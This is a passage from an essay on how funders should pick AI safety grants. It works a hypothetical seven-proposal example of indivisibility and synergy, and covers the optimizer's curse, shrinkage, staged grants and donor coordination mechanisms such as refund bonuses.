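"Complementarity" has a different meaning in conservation, where planners call strategies complementary if they protect different species. The saving therefore came from avoiding overlap, which makes this a study of substitutes. The ranking kept adding strategies that helped species whose chances were already above 50%. The goal made this overlap unusually wasteful, because improving a species' chances from 60% to 90% counted for nothing. The same expert estimates were used to choose the sets and to score them, so the study measures how much a ranking loses if the estimates are right.

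Simple methods may avoid much of that loss. *A comparison of reserve selection algorithms using data on terrestrial vertebrates in Oregon* (Csuti et al., 1997) compared exact optimisation with simpler rules for choosing nature reserves. Several of the simpler rules, which choose one site at a time and take account of the species already covered, came close to the optimum. For substitutes, recalculating cost-effectiveness after each choice may therefore recover most of what a fixed ranking loses, as the greedy rule's 63% guarantee suggests.

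Rivers are a better test of complements in this report's sense. Any barrier can block migrating fish from the river above it, so removing an upper dam may achieve nothing while a lower one remains. Neeson and colleagues (2015), in *Enhancing ecosystem restoration efficiency through spatial and temporal coordination*, modelled 661 rivers flowing into the North American Great Lakes, with at least 6,692 dams and 232,068 road crossings. Planning removals across the whole basin was nine times as efficient at reconnecting fish to their breeding grounds as planning each river's removals separately. Spending all the money at once was up to ten times as efficient as spreading the same total over annual budgets.

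The ninefold gain comes from comparing one pooled budget with many small ones, so it doesn't isolate the loss from ranking. Some of the gain presumably came from moving money to rivers where it would do more, which a good ranking could also have achieved. The result for annual budgets is closer to Lorie and Savage's problem, because a budget that must be spent each year can't pay for a dam that costs more than one year's money, however many kilometres of river lie behind it.

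## A worked example with seven AI safety proposals

A hypothetical funder has $100 million and seven proposals, each of which it must fund in full or not at all. All the figures are made up, and the list is short enough to check by hand.

| Proposal | Cost | Standalone value in risk points | Risk points per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | $10 million | 4 | 0.40 |
| Policy group | $10 million | 3 | 0.30 |
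| Incident database | $10 million | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| Interpretability programme | $60 million | 15 | 0.25 |
| Security audits | $20 million | 4.8 | 0.24 |
| Evaluation organisation | $40 million | 8 | 0.20 |
| Chip registry | $50 million | 2 | 0.04 |

The proposals' benefits can be added together, except that the registry and the evaluation organisation remove 15 points more as a pair than the sum of their standalone values. The registry would show which developers have enough chips to train a dangerous model, including developers that would never ask for a test, and the evaluation organisation could then test their models. The pair therefore removes 8 + 2 + 15 = 25 points for $90 million.

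### What the ranking buys with $100 million

Under the ranking rule, the funder makes these choices.

| Proposal | Cost | Money available | Decision | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | $10 million | $100 million | Fund | 4 |
| Policy group | $10 million | $90 million | Fund | 7 |
| Incident database | $10 million | $80 million | Fund | 9.6 |
| Interpretability programme | $60 million | $70 million | Fund | 24.6 |
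| Security audits | $20 million | $10 million | Skip | 24.6 |
| Evaluation organisation | $40 million | $10 million | Skip | 24.6 |
| Chip registry | $50 million | $10 million | Skip | 24.6 |

It ends with 24.6 points and $10 million unspent. The audits cost $20 million, so the funder can afford them if it drops the database, which cost $10 million. This swap loses 2.6 points and gains 4.8, for a total of 26.8, which is the best the funder can do if it ignores the interaction.

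With the interaction included, a different set wins.

| Set | Cost | Standalone values | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking: fellowships, policy group, database, interpretability | $90 million | 24.6 | 0 | 24.6 |
| Best set ignoring the interaction: fellowships, policy group, audits, interpretability | $100 million | 26.8 | 0 | 26.8 |
| Best set overall: evaluation organisation, registry, fellowships | $100 million | 14 | 15 | 29 |

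Choosing by the ranking gives up 4.4 points, or 15% of the maximum possible. Half of the loss comes from indivisibility and half from the missed interaction. The best set includes the two lowest-ranked proposals and only one of the four chosen by ranking. Recalculating the ratios after each purchase wouldn't help, because the funder never buys either of the two interacting proposals.

### The same list with $80 million

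With $80 million the funder can't afford the pair, so any loss comes from indivisibility alone.

| Proposal | Cost | Money available | Decision | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | $10 million | $80 million | Fund | 4 |
| Policy group | $10 million | $70 million | Fund | 7 |
| Incident database | $10 million | $60 million | Fund | 9.6 |
| Interpretability programme | $60 million | $50 million | Skip | 9.6 |
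| Security audits | $20 million | $50 million | Fund | 14.4 |
| Evaluation organisation | $40 million | $30 million | Skip | 14.4 |
| Chip registry | $50 million | $30 million | Skip | 14.4 |

The fellowships, the policy group and the interpretability programme together cost exactly $80 million and remove 22 points. Following the ranking removes only 14.4, because funding a database that removes 2.6 points leaves too little money for the interpretability programme, which removes 15. Choosing the better of the ranked set and the best single project barely helps here, since it raises the total only to the interpretability programme's 15 points.

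A smaller budget has made the loss much larger, but there is no steady trend.

| Budget | Ranking | Best set | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | 14.4 | 22 | 35% |
| $90 million | 24.6 | 25 | 2% |
| $100 million | 24.6 | 29 | 15% |
| $110 million | 29.4 | 32 | 8% |
| $120 million | 29.4 | 34.6 | 15% |

At $90 million the ranking is almost perfect, but that doesn't show that the method is safe at other budgets. The loss depends on which project falls at the budget limit, so the funder has to check again whenever the budget or the list of projects changes.

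### Listing the pair as one bundle

The obvious fix is to rank the evaluation organisation and the registry as a single option. Together they score 25 points for $90 million, or 0.278 points per million dollars, which puts them third.

| Option | Cost | Money available | Decision | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | $10 million | $100 million | Fund | 4 |
| Policy group | $10 million | $90 million | Fund | 7 |
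| Evaluation organisation and registry | $90 million | $80 million | Skip | 7 |
| Incident database | $10 million | $80 million | Fund | 9.6 |
| Interpretability programme | $60 million | $70 million | Fund | 24.6 |
| Security audits | $20 million | $10 million | Skip | 24.6 |

The funder ends up with the same four projects as before. It buys the policy group first, because that has a slightly better ratio than the bundle, and is then $10 million short of the bundle's cost.

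If a reviewer had scored the policy group at 2.7 points instead of 3, the bundle would have come second and the funder would have reached 29 points.

Comparing the ranked set with the best single option corrects the mistake, as it did with the laboratory and the enforcement office. The bundle alone removes 25 points, slightly more than the ranked set's 24.6, and the remaining $10 million pays for the fellowships.

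### How large the interaction must be

The figure of 15 points is the least certain on the list, so the funder should know how wrong it can be before the choice changes. Without any interaction, the pair and the fellowships remove 14 points, against 26.8 for the best set that leaves the pair out. The switching value is therefore 26.8 − 14 = 12.8 points. (Comparing the pair with the ranking's own set would give 10.6, which is too low, because the funder has a better alternative than that set.)

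Suppose the funder gains the extra 15 points only if a legislature passes a law that makes developers register their chips and submit to tests. The funder must commit its money before the vote.

| | Law passes | Law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and fellowships | 29 | 14 |
| Best set without the pair | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| Difference | +2.2 | −12.8 |

The funder is risking 12.8 points to gain 2.2. If the law passes with probability *p*, the pair is the better choice only when 15*p* is more than 12.8. That requires *p* to be above about 85%, and few contested bills are that likely to pass.

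If the extra were 60 points, the pair and the fellowships would remove 74 points after a successful vote. The funder would still risk losing 12.8 points but could gain 47.2, so spending nine tenths of the budget on the pair would be justified if the law's chance of passing were above 12.8/60, or about 21%.

The policy group might also raise the chance of the law. Replacing the fellowships with the policy group loses 1 point of standalone value, so the swap would be worthwhile if it raised that chance by more than 1/15, or 6.7 percentage points. With the 60-point extra, the threshold would be 1.7 percentage points. A list of interactions between pairs would leave this out, because the policy group adds nothing extra unless the funder also funds both the registry and the evaluation organisation.

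### Could errors in the estimates outweigh all this?

Someone who prefers simple rankings can accept this arithmetic and still object that nobody knows the figures to one decimal place. The best possible selection improves on the ranking by 4.4 points, but if the interpretability programme is worth half its estimate, that single error is 7.5 points. On this view, a funder should rank the proposals quickly and spend its time improving the estimates.

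Surveys of experts support the premise that the errors are large. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts about AI from a standing group of experts. Disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. A funder who consults only one expert therefore sees about half of the variation, even if that expert gives an honest range.

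The size of the risk is in dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the same panel's answers from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if progress is rapid by 2030. A project that removes one hundredth of the risk is therefore worth 2 risk points in the slow case and 10 in the rapid one. For catastrophes by 2030, the medians are 0.08% and 1%, a proportionally wider gap. These medians don't show the spread among individual experts.

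A funder needs to know how far the risk would fall, but there is less evidence about that. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years, first if organisations carry on as they are and then if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger. In the first case, the experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24. In the second, they put it above 10% for five and above 5% for all 24.

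Those answers cover every mitigation at once, so they can't be divided among an audit team, a registry and a policy group. MIT also counts $100 billion of damage as catastrophic, a much lower threshold than the deaths of a tenth of humanity. A funder who took one project's score from each survey would be adding up different things.

Some of the disagreement shrinks with evidence. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of skill in biology. For a later study, the forecasters saw each other's forecasts and the results of a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. Their estimates of biological risk then moved into a notably narrower range, according to Forecasting Research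 Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Few AI safety proposals have evidence from a trial like this.

### Which errors affect the choice

Careful selection can still be useful when the estimates contain large errors. If the total risk is a fifth of what the funder thought, every score falls to a fifth of its value, including the interaction, and the best set stays the same. Disagreement about the overall risk therefore matters a great deal for deciding between AI safety and malaria nets, but much less for choosing among the seven proposals. Disagreement about the source of the danger can change the order, for example if people disagree about whether it comes more from deceptive models or from developers who evade the rules.

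Errors in a project's estimated value also cancel when two sets share that project. The ranking's set and the 26.8-point set both contain the interpretability programme and differ only in the database and the audits, so the choice between them is the same whether the programme is worth 15 points or 7.5.

Suppose the true values are independent and normally distributed, each centered on its estimate with a standard deviation of half that estimate. The 2.2-point advantage of the audits over the database then has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so the swap has a 79% chance of being an improvement. Moving from that set to the pair also has an expected gain of 2.2 points, but because it replaces nearly the whole portfolio, the standard deviation is 11.7 points and the chance of an improvement is only 57%.

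Both moves still gain 2.2 points on average, so noise alone is no reason to refuse them. To refuse them, a funder needs a reason to think that the estimates for the chosen set are too high on average. Choosing the set by estimated value gives the funder that reason.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose two projects are each worth 10 points, and an unbiased reviewer is equally likely to score each one at 8 or 12. Of the four equally likely results, one has both projects at 8 and the other three have at least one at 12. If the funder picks the project with the higher score, the winning score averages (8 + 12 + 12 + 12)/4 = 11, which is one point too high even though the reviewer's scores are right on average. With ten such projects, the winner would almost always score 12.

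Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it arises even when no individual estimate is biased. Bidders at auctions have a similar problem. In the 1969 sale of Alaska North Slope leases, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, according to a review cited in *Decision System Engineering* (2026).

If three options are all truly worth the same and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options the figure is about 2. Differences between the options reduce the effect, as these results from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) show. (Their original paper had understated the disappointment through an error in the simulation.)

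| Gap between true values, in standard deviations of the error | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is greatest in the top row, but the funder loses nothing by its choice because the options are equally good. A statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), also notes that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast, which needn't mean a bad decision.

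The decision itself gets worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, uses a simulation to compare 15 "grounded" charities with 15 "speculative" ones. Their true effects came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for the grounded charities and 200 for the speculative ones.

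The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and picking it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and picked the grounded charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives. This result depends on the two groups being equally good on average, which, as titotal points out, may not be true of real causes.

Ranking also means choosing the proposals with the highest estimates, so it is still subject to the curse. Its defenders can claim only that it relies on fewer doubtful estimates. In this example, a ranking needs seven estimates, while a full comparison of sets needs those seven plus an interaction estimate for each of the 21 pairs and possibly for each of the 35 triples.

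### Why invented synergies are especially exposed

Suppose none of the 21 pairs interacts, and an analyst estimates each interaction with an independent, normally distributed error. The largest estimate will be about 1.9 standard deviations above zero on average. If the standard deviation is 8 points, that is a synergy of about 15 points where none exists, as large as the synergy in the example.

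Smaller errors can also change the choice. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the largest imaginary synergy averages 3.8 points. The interpretability programme and the evaluation organisation together cost $100 million and remove 23 points. An imaginary synergy of 3.8 between them would raise their apparent total to 26.8, the same as the true best set.

Estimates of interactions probably have larger errors than estimates of standalone values. Analysts can judge a fellowship scheme by its past fellows and an audit firm by its past audits. But a registry and an evaluation organisation that don't yet exist have never worked together, so analysts have to imagine how they would. Analysts also tend to hear more about synergy than about overlap, because applicants want to show that their project would make others more valuable and have little reason to mention that another group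 already does the work.

In one real case, the synergies were small. Liesiö, Kee and Malo (2024), in *Modeling project interactions in multiattribute portfolio decision analysis*, reanalysed ten corporate research projects in which 32 of the 45 pairs had a positive interaction. The projects' own values add up to 4.72 on the company's scale, and all 32 interactions add up to 0.32, about 7% as much. In the invented example, the interaction supplies 15 of the best set's 29 points. A funder who is told of a synergy that large should ask for unusually good evidence.

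### The cost of ignoring synergies altogether

However, a rule that ignores interactions does badly if strong ones exist. Liesiö and colleagues also simulated lists of 30 projects with a budget that covered half of the total cost. When the interactions varied widely in strength, the best set chosen by ignoring them achieved on average only about half of the possible value. When they were weak, the loss was much smaller. In the simulations with only pairwise interactions, including the largest fifth of them was enough to secure most of the value, so an analyst may need to estimate only a few.

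*Fast and frugal heuristics for portfolio decisions with positive project interactions* (Durbach, Algorta and colleagues, 2020) tested simple selection rules in simulations of 50 projects. Rules that ignored interactions performed too poorly to recommend in general. Another rule drops every project that doesn't interact with any other and ranks the rest by standalone value per dollar. It doesn't require estimates of how strong the interactions are, yet it achieved about 80% of the available gains once the budget reached 30% of the total cost.

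In the seven-proposal example, this shortcut keeps only the evaluation organisation and the registry, which together remove 25 points. But it would keep the same two even if their interaction were worth only 1 point, and they would then remove only 11. The shortcut did well in the simulations because the interactions there were large. On average, they supplied between 22% and 65% of the best portfolio's value, depending on the budget and the interaction strength the researchers chose.

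People can easily miss synergies as well as imagine them. Durbach and colleagues also gave 75 students a small selection task on a computer. Without interactions, 51 of 73 found a best set. With interactions, which the students had to discover by trying out combinations, 16 of 74 did.

Both sets of simulations score the portfolios with the true interaction values. They show how much a funder can gain from good estimates of synergy, but they don't answer the objection that a funder's estimates may be bad, because neither set tests the effect of getting those values wrong.

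### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior guess, and to pull harder when the estimate is noisier. The adjusted value is

*α* × estimate + (1 − *α*) × prior guess,

where

*α* = 1/(1 + (spread of errors/spread of true values)²).

In titotal's simulation, *α* is 0.8 for the grounded charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, and the prior guess is zero, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded one's to get the same adjusted value. Choosing by the adjusted values did better than either simple policy and picked the right group 75% of the time.

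We can apply the same two factors to the seven proposals, 0.8 to the standalone values and 0.2 to the interaction. Zero is a natural prior guess for an interaction, since most pairs of projects are largely unrelated.

| | Best set without the pair | Pair and fellowships, extra of 15 | Pair and fellowships, extra of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 26.8 | 29 | 74 |
| After shrinking | 21.4 | 14.2 | 23.2 |

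The 15-point synergy shrinks to 3, and the pair loses badly. The 60-point synergy shrinks to 12, and the pair still wins narrowly. Shrinking every figure by the same factor would not have changed the order of the sets, which is why the swap of the database for the audits still holds.

The 15-point synergy justifies the pair only if its own factor is above 0.68. That requires the typical error in estimating synergies to be less than about 0.7 times the true spread of synergies, which seems optimistic for institutions that don't exist yet.

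Shrinkage has worked well where there is plenty of data. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, 2026) applied it to product experiments at Meta, where the experiments selected for launch tend to have inflated results. Their method estimates the prior from the data and gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor. It reduced the bias more than existing methods.

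An AI safety funder has no comparable record, because nobody can look up how much catastrophic risk last year's grants removed, so it has to guess both spreads in the formula. As titotal notes, errors that several estimates share make the curse weaker, so a funder that treats the errors as independent will shrink its estimates too much. It will also shrink them too much if reviewers have already checked the top proposals and corrected some of the overestimates.

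According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly because of these difficulties. It does discount particular evidence, such as the estimated effect of deworming programmes on income, which rests mainly on follow-ups to one experiment and which GiveWell multiplies by 0.13. An AI safety funder could similarly apply a standard discount to synergies, set before it sees the proposals so that nobody can adjust it to favour a particular one.

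### Ranges and several models

A range can be easier to defend than a single figure, but the funder should use its average to choose between sets of proposals. Suppose reviewers say that the interaction is between 0 and 20 points, with every value equally likely. The average is 10, so the pair and the fellowships remove an expected 24 points, and the funder should choose the 26.8-point set. The 36% chance that the interaction exceeds the switching value of 12.8 does not change that choice.

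If the reviewers raise the top of the range to 60, the average rises to 30 and the pair is clearly the better choice. The decision therefore depends on the top of the range, where the reviewers probably have the least evidence. They should have to explain what would produce a result that high, and they should give their ranges before they learn the switching value.

A funder can also test each set under several models. The four models here combine two possible values for the interpretability programme, 15 or 7.5 points, with two for the interaction, 0 or 15 points. The small-projects set contains the fellowships, policy group, database, audits and evaluation organisation, and costs $90 million. The last column gives each set's largest shortfall from the best available choice across the four models.

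| Set | 15 points, no interaction | 15 points, interaction | 7.5 points, no interaction | 7.5 points, interaction | Average | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 24.6 | 24.6 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Best set without the pair | 26.8 | 26.8 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 23.1 | 9.7 |
| Pair and fellowships | 14 | 29 | 14 | 29 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| Small projects | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 6.6 |

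The set chosen by the ranking comes last on average, and it does worse than the best set without the pair under every model. So even a funder who completely distrusts the synergy has no reason to choose it. A funder who thinks the four models are equally likely and wants the greatest expected reduction in risk would choose the set with audits. The small-projects set averages 0.7 points less than the set with audits, but its worst shortfall is much smaller, which makes it attractive to a funder who has no idea how to weight the models. It also leaves $10 million unspent.

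Averaging over models gives little protection against an extreme one. If one model has a 60-point interaction and the others have none, the pair wins once that model's weight exceeds 21%. In the comments on *The best cause will disappoint you*, one reader recommends "cluster thinking", described by the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, which compares the decisions that different perspectives support and limits the influence of uncertain perspectives, however large the benefits they imply. Another commenter replies that the evidence cited for this approach comes from forecasters who combine predictions, not decisions.

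A commenter from Coefficient Giving writes in the same discussion that the curse is a problem there too and is one reason to favour "worldview diversification", which means dividing a budget among different sets of assumptions. Indivisible projects limit how far a funder can do this. If the funder with $100 million gives half to people who believe in the synergy and half to people who don't, the believers can afford the registry or the evaluation organisation, but not both.

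## Making large grants in stages and with other donors

The funder in the worked example had to choose once and pay alone. Real funders can pay for a project in stages or split the cost with other donors, and either approach can justify a project that one donor shouldn't fund outright. Coefficient Giving supplies a large share of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so how it pays for projects affects most other donors.

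### Coefficient Giving's move towards larger grants

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organization has historically worked in a "marginalist" mode. It tries to make another dollar do about the same amount of good in each of its funds, so it moves money to funds with higher marginal returns until the returns are equal. This applies the exchange argument for divisible projects to a whole foundation.

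Berger now wants staff to pay more attention to ambitious goals and less to these trade-offs, partly because nearly every fund has a larger budget in 2026. He adds that many of the organisation's best grants were "deeply inframarginal". A grant is *inframarginal* if it is well above the funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness ratio the funder will accept, so it would be funded even with a smaller budget. For many of these grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or practically create the organisation. Such grants would be missing from a ranking, which only includes proposals that already exist.

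Suppose the bar is 0.2 risk points per million dollars and a grantmaker has three free months. Reviewing $20 million of renewals worth 0.22 points per million would gain 0.4 points over what the money would achieve at the bar. Searching for someone to found a $10 million organisation worth 0.5 points per million would gain 3 points if it succeeded, or 0.75 on average if the chance of success is one in four. The search is the better use of the time, although on average it leads to only an eighth as much grant spending.

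Berger still values the funding bar because a funder that supports anything above it doesn't need its own theory of which strategy will work, and so stays open to grantees who know more about their local context. He worries that a funder with a grand plan will start treating grantees almost like subcontractors.

In March, Berger wrote that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because creating new organisations takes much more staff time per dollar than expanding old ones. Coefficient Giving nevertheless committed $352 million in August, out of the at least $1 billion it expects to commit to AI safety this year. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is larger than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave in 2025 across more than 200 grants.

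Existing grantees are growing too. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is getting more than $70 million over two years. To find new projects, the funder has launched a public call for founders, described in Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, with talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. The funder says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

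These figures show that a major funder is making larger bets and creating some of its own options. They don't show that the grants reduce more risk, because they measure only spending. Some of the extra money pays for higher salaries and more computing power, so spending can rise faster than the amount of research. Coefficient Giving treats the dollar totals only as a proxy for how many promising opportunities it is finding. Berger's past examples are successes chosen with hindsight, so they can't show how often similar grants failed.

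### Paying for information first

One of those successes began with a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project, which became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS started with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people. A small first grant like this produces some early results, which the funder can use to decide whether to continue or stop.

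Suppose a $50 million project has a 40% chance of removing 20 risk points and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected benefit is 8 points, but the same money would remove 10 points elsewhere, at 0.2 points per million dollars. The funder should therefore reject the project if it must pay for everything at once.

Now suppose the first $5 million pays for a pilot. If the pilot always correctly shows whether the project will work, the funder pays the other $45 million only 40% of the time. The expected benefit is still 8 points, but the expected cost falls to $5 million + 0.4 × $45 million = $23 million, which would remove only 4.6 points if spent elsewhere. The staged project is 3.4 points better than the alternative.

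| Plan | Chance of paying in full | Expected points | Expected cost | Gain over spending the money elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for everything at once | 100% | 8 | $50 million | −2 |
| Pilot that is always right | 40% | 8 | $23 million | +3.4 |
| Pilot that is right 80% of the time | 44% | 6.4 | $24.8 million | +1.44 |
| Pilot that reveals nothing | 0% | 0 | $5 million | −1 |

In the third row, the pilot gives a good result for 80% of projects that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't. A good result raises the chance of success from 40% to 73%, which justifies spending the other $45 million. In the last row, the chance is still 40% after the pilot. The remaining $45 million would buy an expected 8 points here but could buy 9 elsewhere, so the funder stops and has wasted its first grant.

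Worse, a funder that keeps paying uninformative instalments can end up funding the whole project. After three instalments of $5 million, finishing the project costs another $35 million. That money would remove only 7 points if spent elsewhere, while the project is expected to remove 8, so finishing it becomes the better choice.

### When an early stage can't answer the question

Indivisible projects are often the hardest to test on a small scale. A pilot chip register that covers a tenth of the chips would be easy to evade even if a complete one would work. A pilot might also show only that a team can hire engineers and build a database, when the main doubt is whether any government will enforce the rules.

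A small but complete version of the register is more informative. Its developers could record every chip in one company's data centres, then ask an outside team to hide some. This would test whether the register could detect evasion, but not whether other companies would join.

When a project has several necessary parts, the funder can start with the one that is cheap to test and likely to fail. Suppose a project needs a laboratory and a legal agreement. The laboratory costs $40 million and has a 90% chance of working. The agreement costs $2 million to negotiate and has a 30% chance of being signed. The project has a 27% chance of success in either order. If the funder pays for the second part only when the first succeeds, the expected cost is 2 + 0.3 × 40 = $14 million starting with the agreement, compared with 40 + 0.9 × 2 = $41.8 million starting with the laboratory.

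Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. These conditions test whether the organisation can use more money, which is sensible to check with a new group, but they don't directly test whether its research makes AI safer. A team could hire everyone it wanted and still find that its approach fails, although Resolution says evidence of why alignment is hard would also be a useful result.

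Promising the second part in advance lets the organisation plan for growth, which a small grant with no promise does not. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. This counts against long pilots. If the $50 million project had a 60% chance of working, paying at once would gain 2 points over the alternative, and first running a pilot that always predicted the outcome correctly would gain 5.6. But if more than 30% of the project's benefit were lost by waiting for the pilot's results, the funder would do better to pay at once.

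Staging also makes a budget harder to plan. A funder with $100 million could start four of the original projects, each with a 40% chance of success, for $20 million. It would have $80 million left, enough to finish only one. There is a 52% chance that at least two pilots succeed, in which case the funder would need next year's money or another donor to finish the rest.

### Why donors wait for each other

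Other donors may hold back even if they want the same thing. Suppose three donors have $10 million each, and a laboratory would remove 24 risk points, but only if it gets all $30 million. Each donor could instead remove 3 points by spending its money separately, for a total of 9.

A donor's gift raises the total by 21 points, from 3 to 24, if both other donors give, and loses 3 points otherwise. Giving is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that both others give is above one in eight. If they decide independently, each must be at least 35% likely to give. With ten donors and a $100 million laboratory that removes 80 points, the benefit per dollar is the same, but each of the other nine must be at least 69% likely to give, so doubts about each donor can more easily stop a project that all ten want.

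Donors with different interests have another reason to wait. Each hopes that the others will pay for the shared project, so that it can spend more on the causes that only it supports. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors fund projects together, says that "in nonprofit funding, everyone wants to be last", whereas early investors in a good company get more of it per dollar.

### Refunds and seed money

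A *conditional pledge* takes effect only if total pledges reach a target. If they don't, donors keep their money or get it back. The three donors with the same aim can therefore each pledge without risking the loss of 3 points.

*The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reports a test of refunds with real donors. In 1999, the two economists wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida to raise money for a new environmental policy centre. They divided the households at random into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer. They told each group that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price. They promised half the groups a refund if their group missed its target, and told the others that the centre would then spend the money on other costs.

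| Money already raised | Target for the group | Donations without a refund offer | Donations with a refund offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | $202 | $379 |
| 33% | $2,000 | $805 | $863 |
| 67% | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

Refunds raised total donations by 21%. They led to larger gifts but had no clear effect on how many people gave. They also didn't change which computers the centre could buy, because both groups with 67% seed money reached their target and the other four missed theirs by a wide margin.

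Seed money had a much larger effect. Raising it from 10% to 67% multiplied donations by 5.6, because more people gave and their gifts were larger. This fits a theory by the economist James Andreoni, in which nobody gives to a project with a high threshold because nobody else is giving, until a large early gift makes raising the remaining money look achievable. Such a gift may also persuade people that the project is good.

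The average gift was under $45 in every group, so these results are only a rough guide to how foundations would behave. A foundation has more reason to care about a refund because its gift can decide whether a project reaches its target. List and Lucking-Reiley cite a laboratory study in which refunds had a larger effect when the threshold was relatively high. Their own results suggest that a large funder that wants others to join should announce a substantial first contribution, whether or not it offers refunds.

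### Paying donors if a project fails

Even with refunds, a donor who expects the campaign to fail has little reason to pledge. In 1998, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy called the *dominant assurance contract*. He describes it in Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) as a Kickstarter campaign that gives donors their money back plus a bonus if it misses its target.

*Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) sets out the mathematics for one version. Let *h* be the target, *x*ᵢ donor *i*'s pledge, *X* the total pledged and *B* the money set aside for bonuses. If success is worth *θ*ᵢ dollars to the donor, the donor's gain is

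*θ*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ if *X* is at least *h*, and (*x*ᵢ/*X*) × *B* otherwise.

If nobody else pledges, a donor who pledges one dollar will collect the entire bonus fund, so it can't be stable for everyone to refuse. The bonus fund must not be too large, though. When pledges exactly meet the target, a donor who withdraws a dollar makes the campaign fail and receives almost *x*ᵢ*B*/*h*. For the pledges to be stable, every donor must gain at least that much from success. Summed over all donors, this condition means that *B* can be no more than the total value of success minus the target.

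Suppose three donors each value a $30 million laboratory at $15 million and pledge $10 million. Each gains $5 million if the campaign succeeds, and they share a bonus fund if it fails. A donor who made the campaign fail would get only about $1 million from a $3 million fund, so the donors keep their pledges. If the fund were $18 million, each would get about $6 million from failure and would prefer that to success.

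*Donation-based crowdfunding with refund bonuses* reports that bonuses substantially raised the success rate in the laboratory when donors could support several projects, as most AI safety donors can. Bonuses may also signal a project's strength. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas argue that people with strong projects are more willing to offer a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it, and their experiment with investors supports this.

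*Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019) points out that when the bonus doesn't depend on the date of the pledge, donors wait until just before the deadline, and projects can then miss their targets. A larger bonus for early pledges would give donors a reason not to wait. If a charity can't afford a bonus fund, a large foundation would have to supply it.

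### Agreeing on the whole list before paying

Donors can also make their decisions conditional on each other's without running a separate campaign for each project. Lightcone Commons launched in 2026 with software that grew out of work on the S-process. Each funder lists the order in which it would give money to projects, or to evaluators who choose projects for it. When funders support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets for the round.

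Suppose one funder has $4 million and would give a project up to $100,000, and another has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 four to one, paying $80,000 and $20,000. The second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

According to the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, each funder can see where everyone's money would go before committing its own. If one funder changes its plans, the others can change theirs. The round normally ends only when everyone approves, and each funder then has two months to pay. The platform bars funders that don't pay from future rounds. Like a refund, these rules protect a donor from paying for a laboratory that the others then abandon.

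The post also describes a way to fund urgent projects without paying the cost of going first. A grantor can give a project $10,000 immediately, and the first $10,000 that the next round assigns to the project goes back to the grantor's budget. If the round assigns less than $10,000, the grantor covers the difference.

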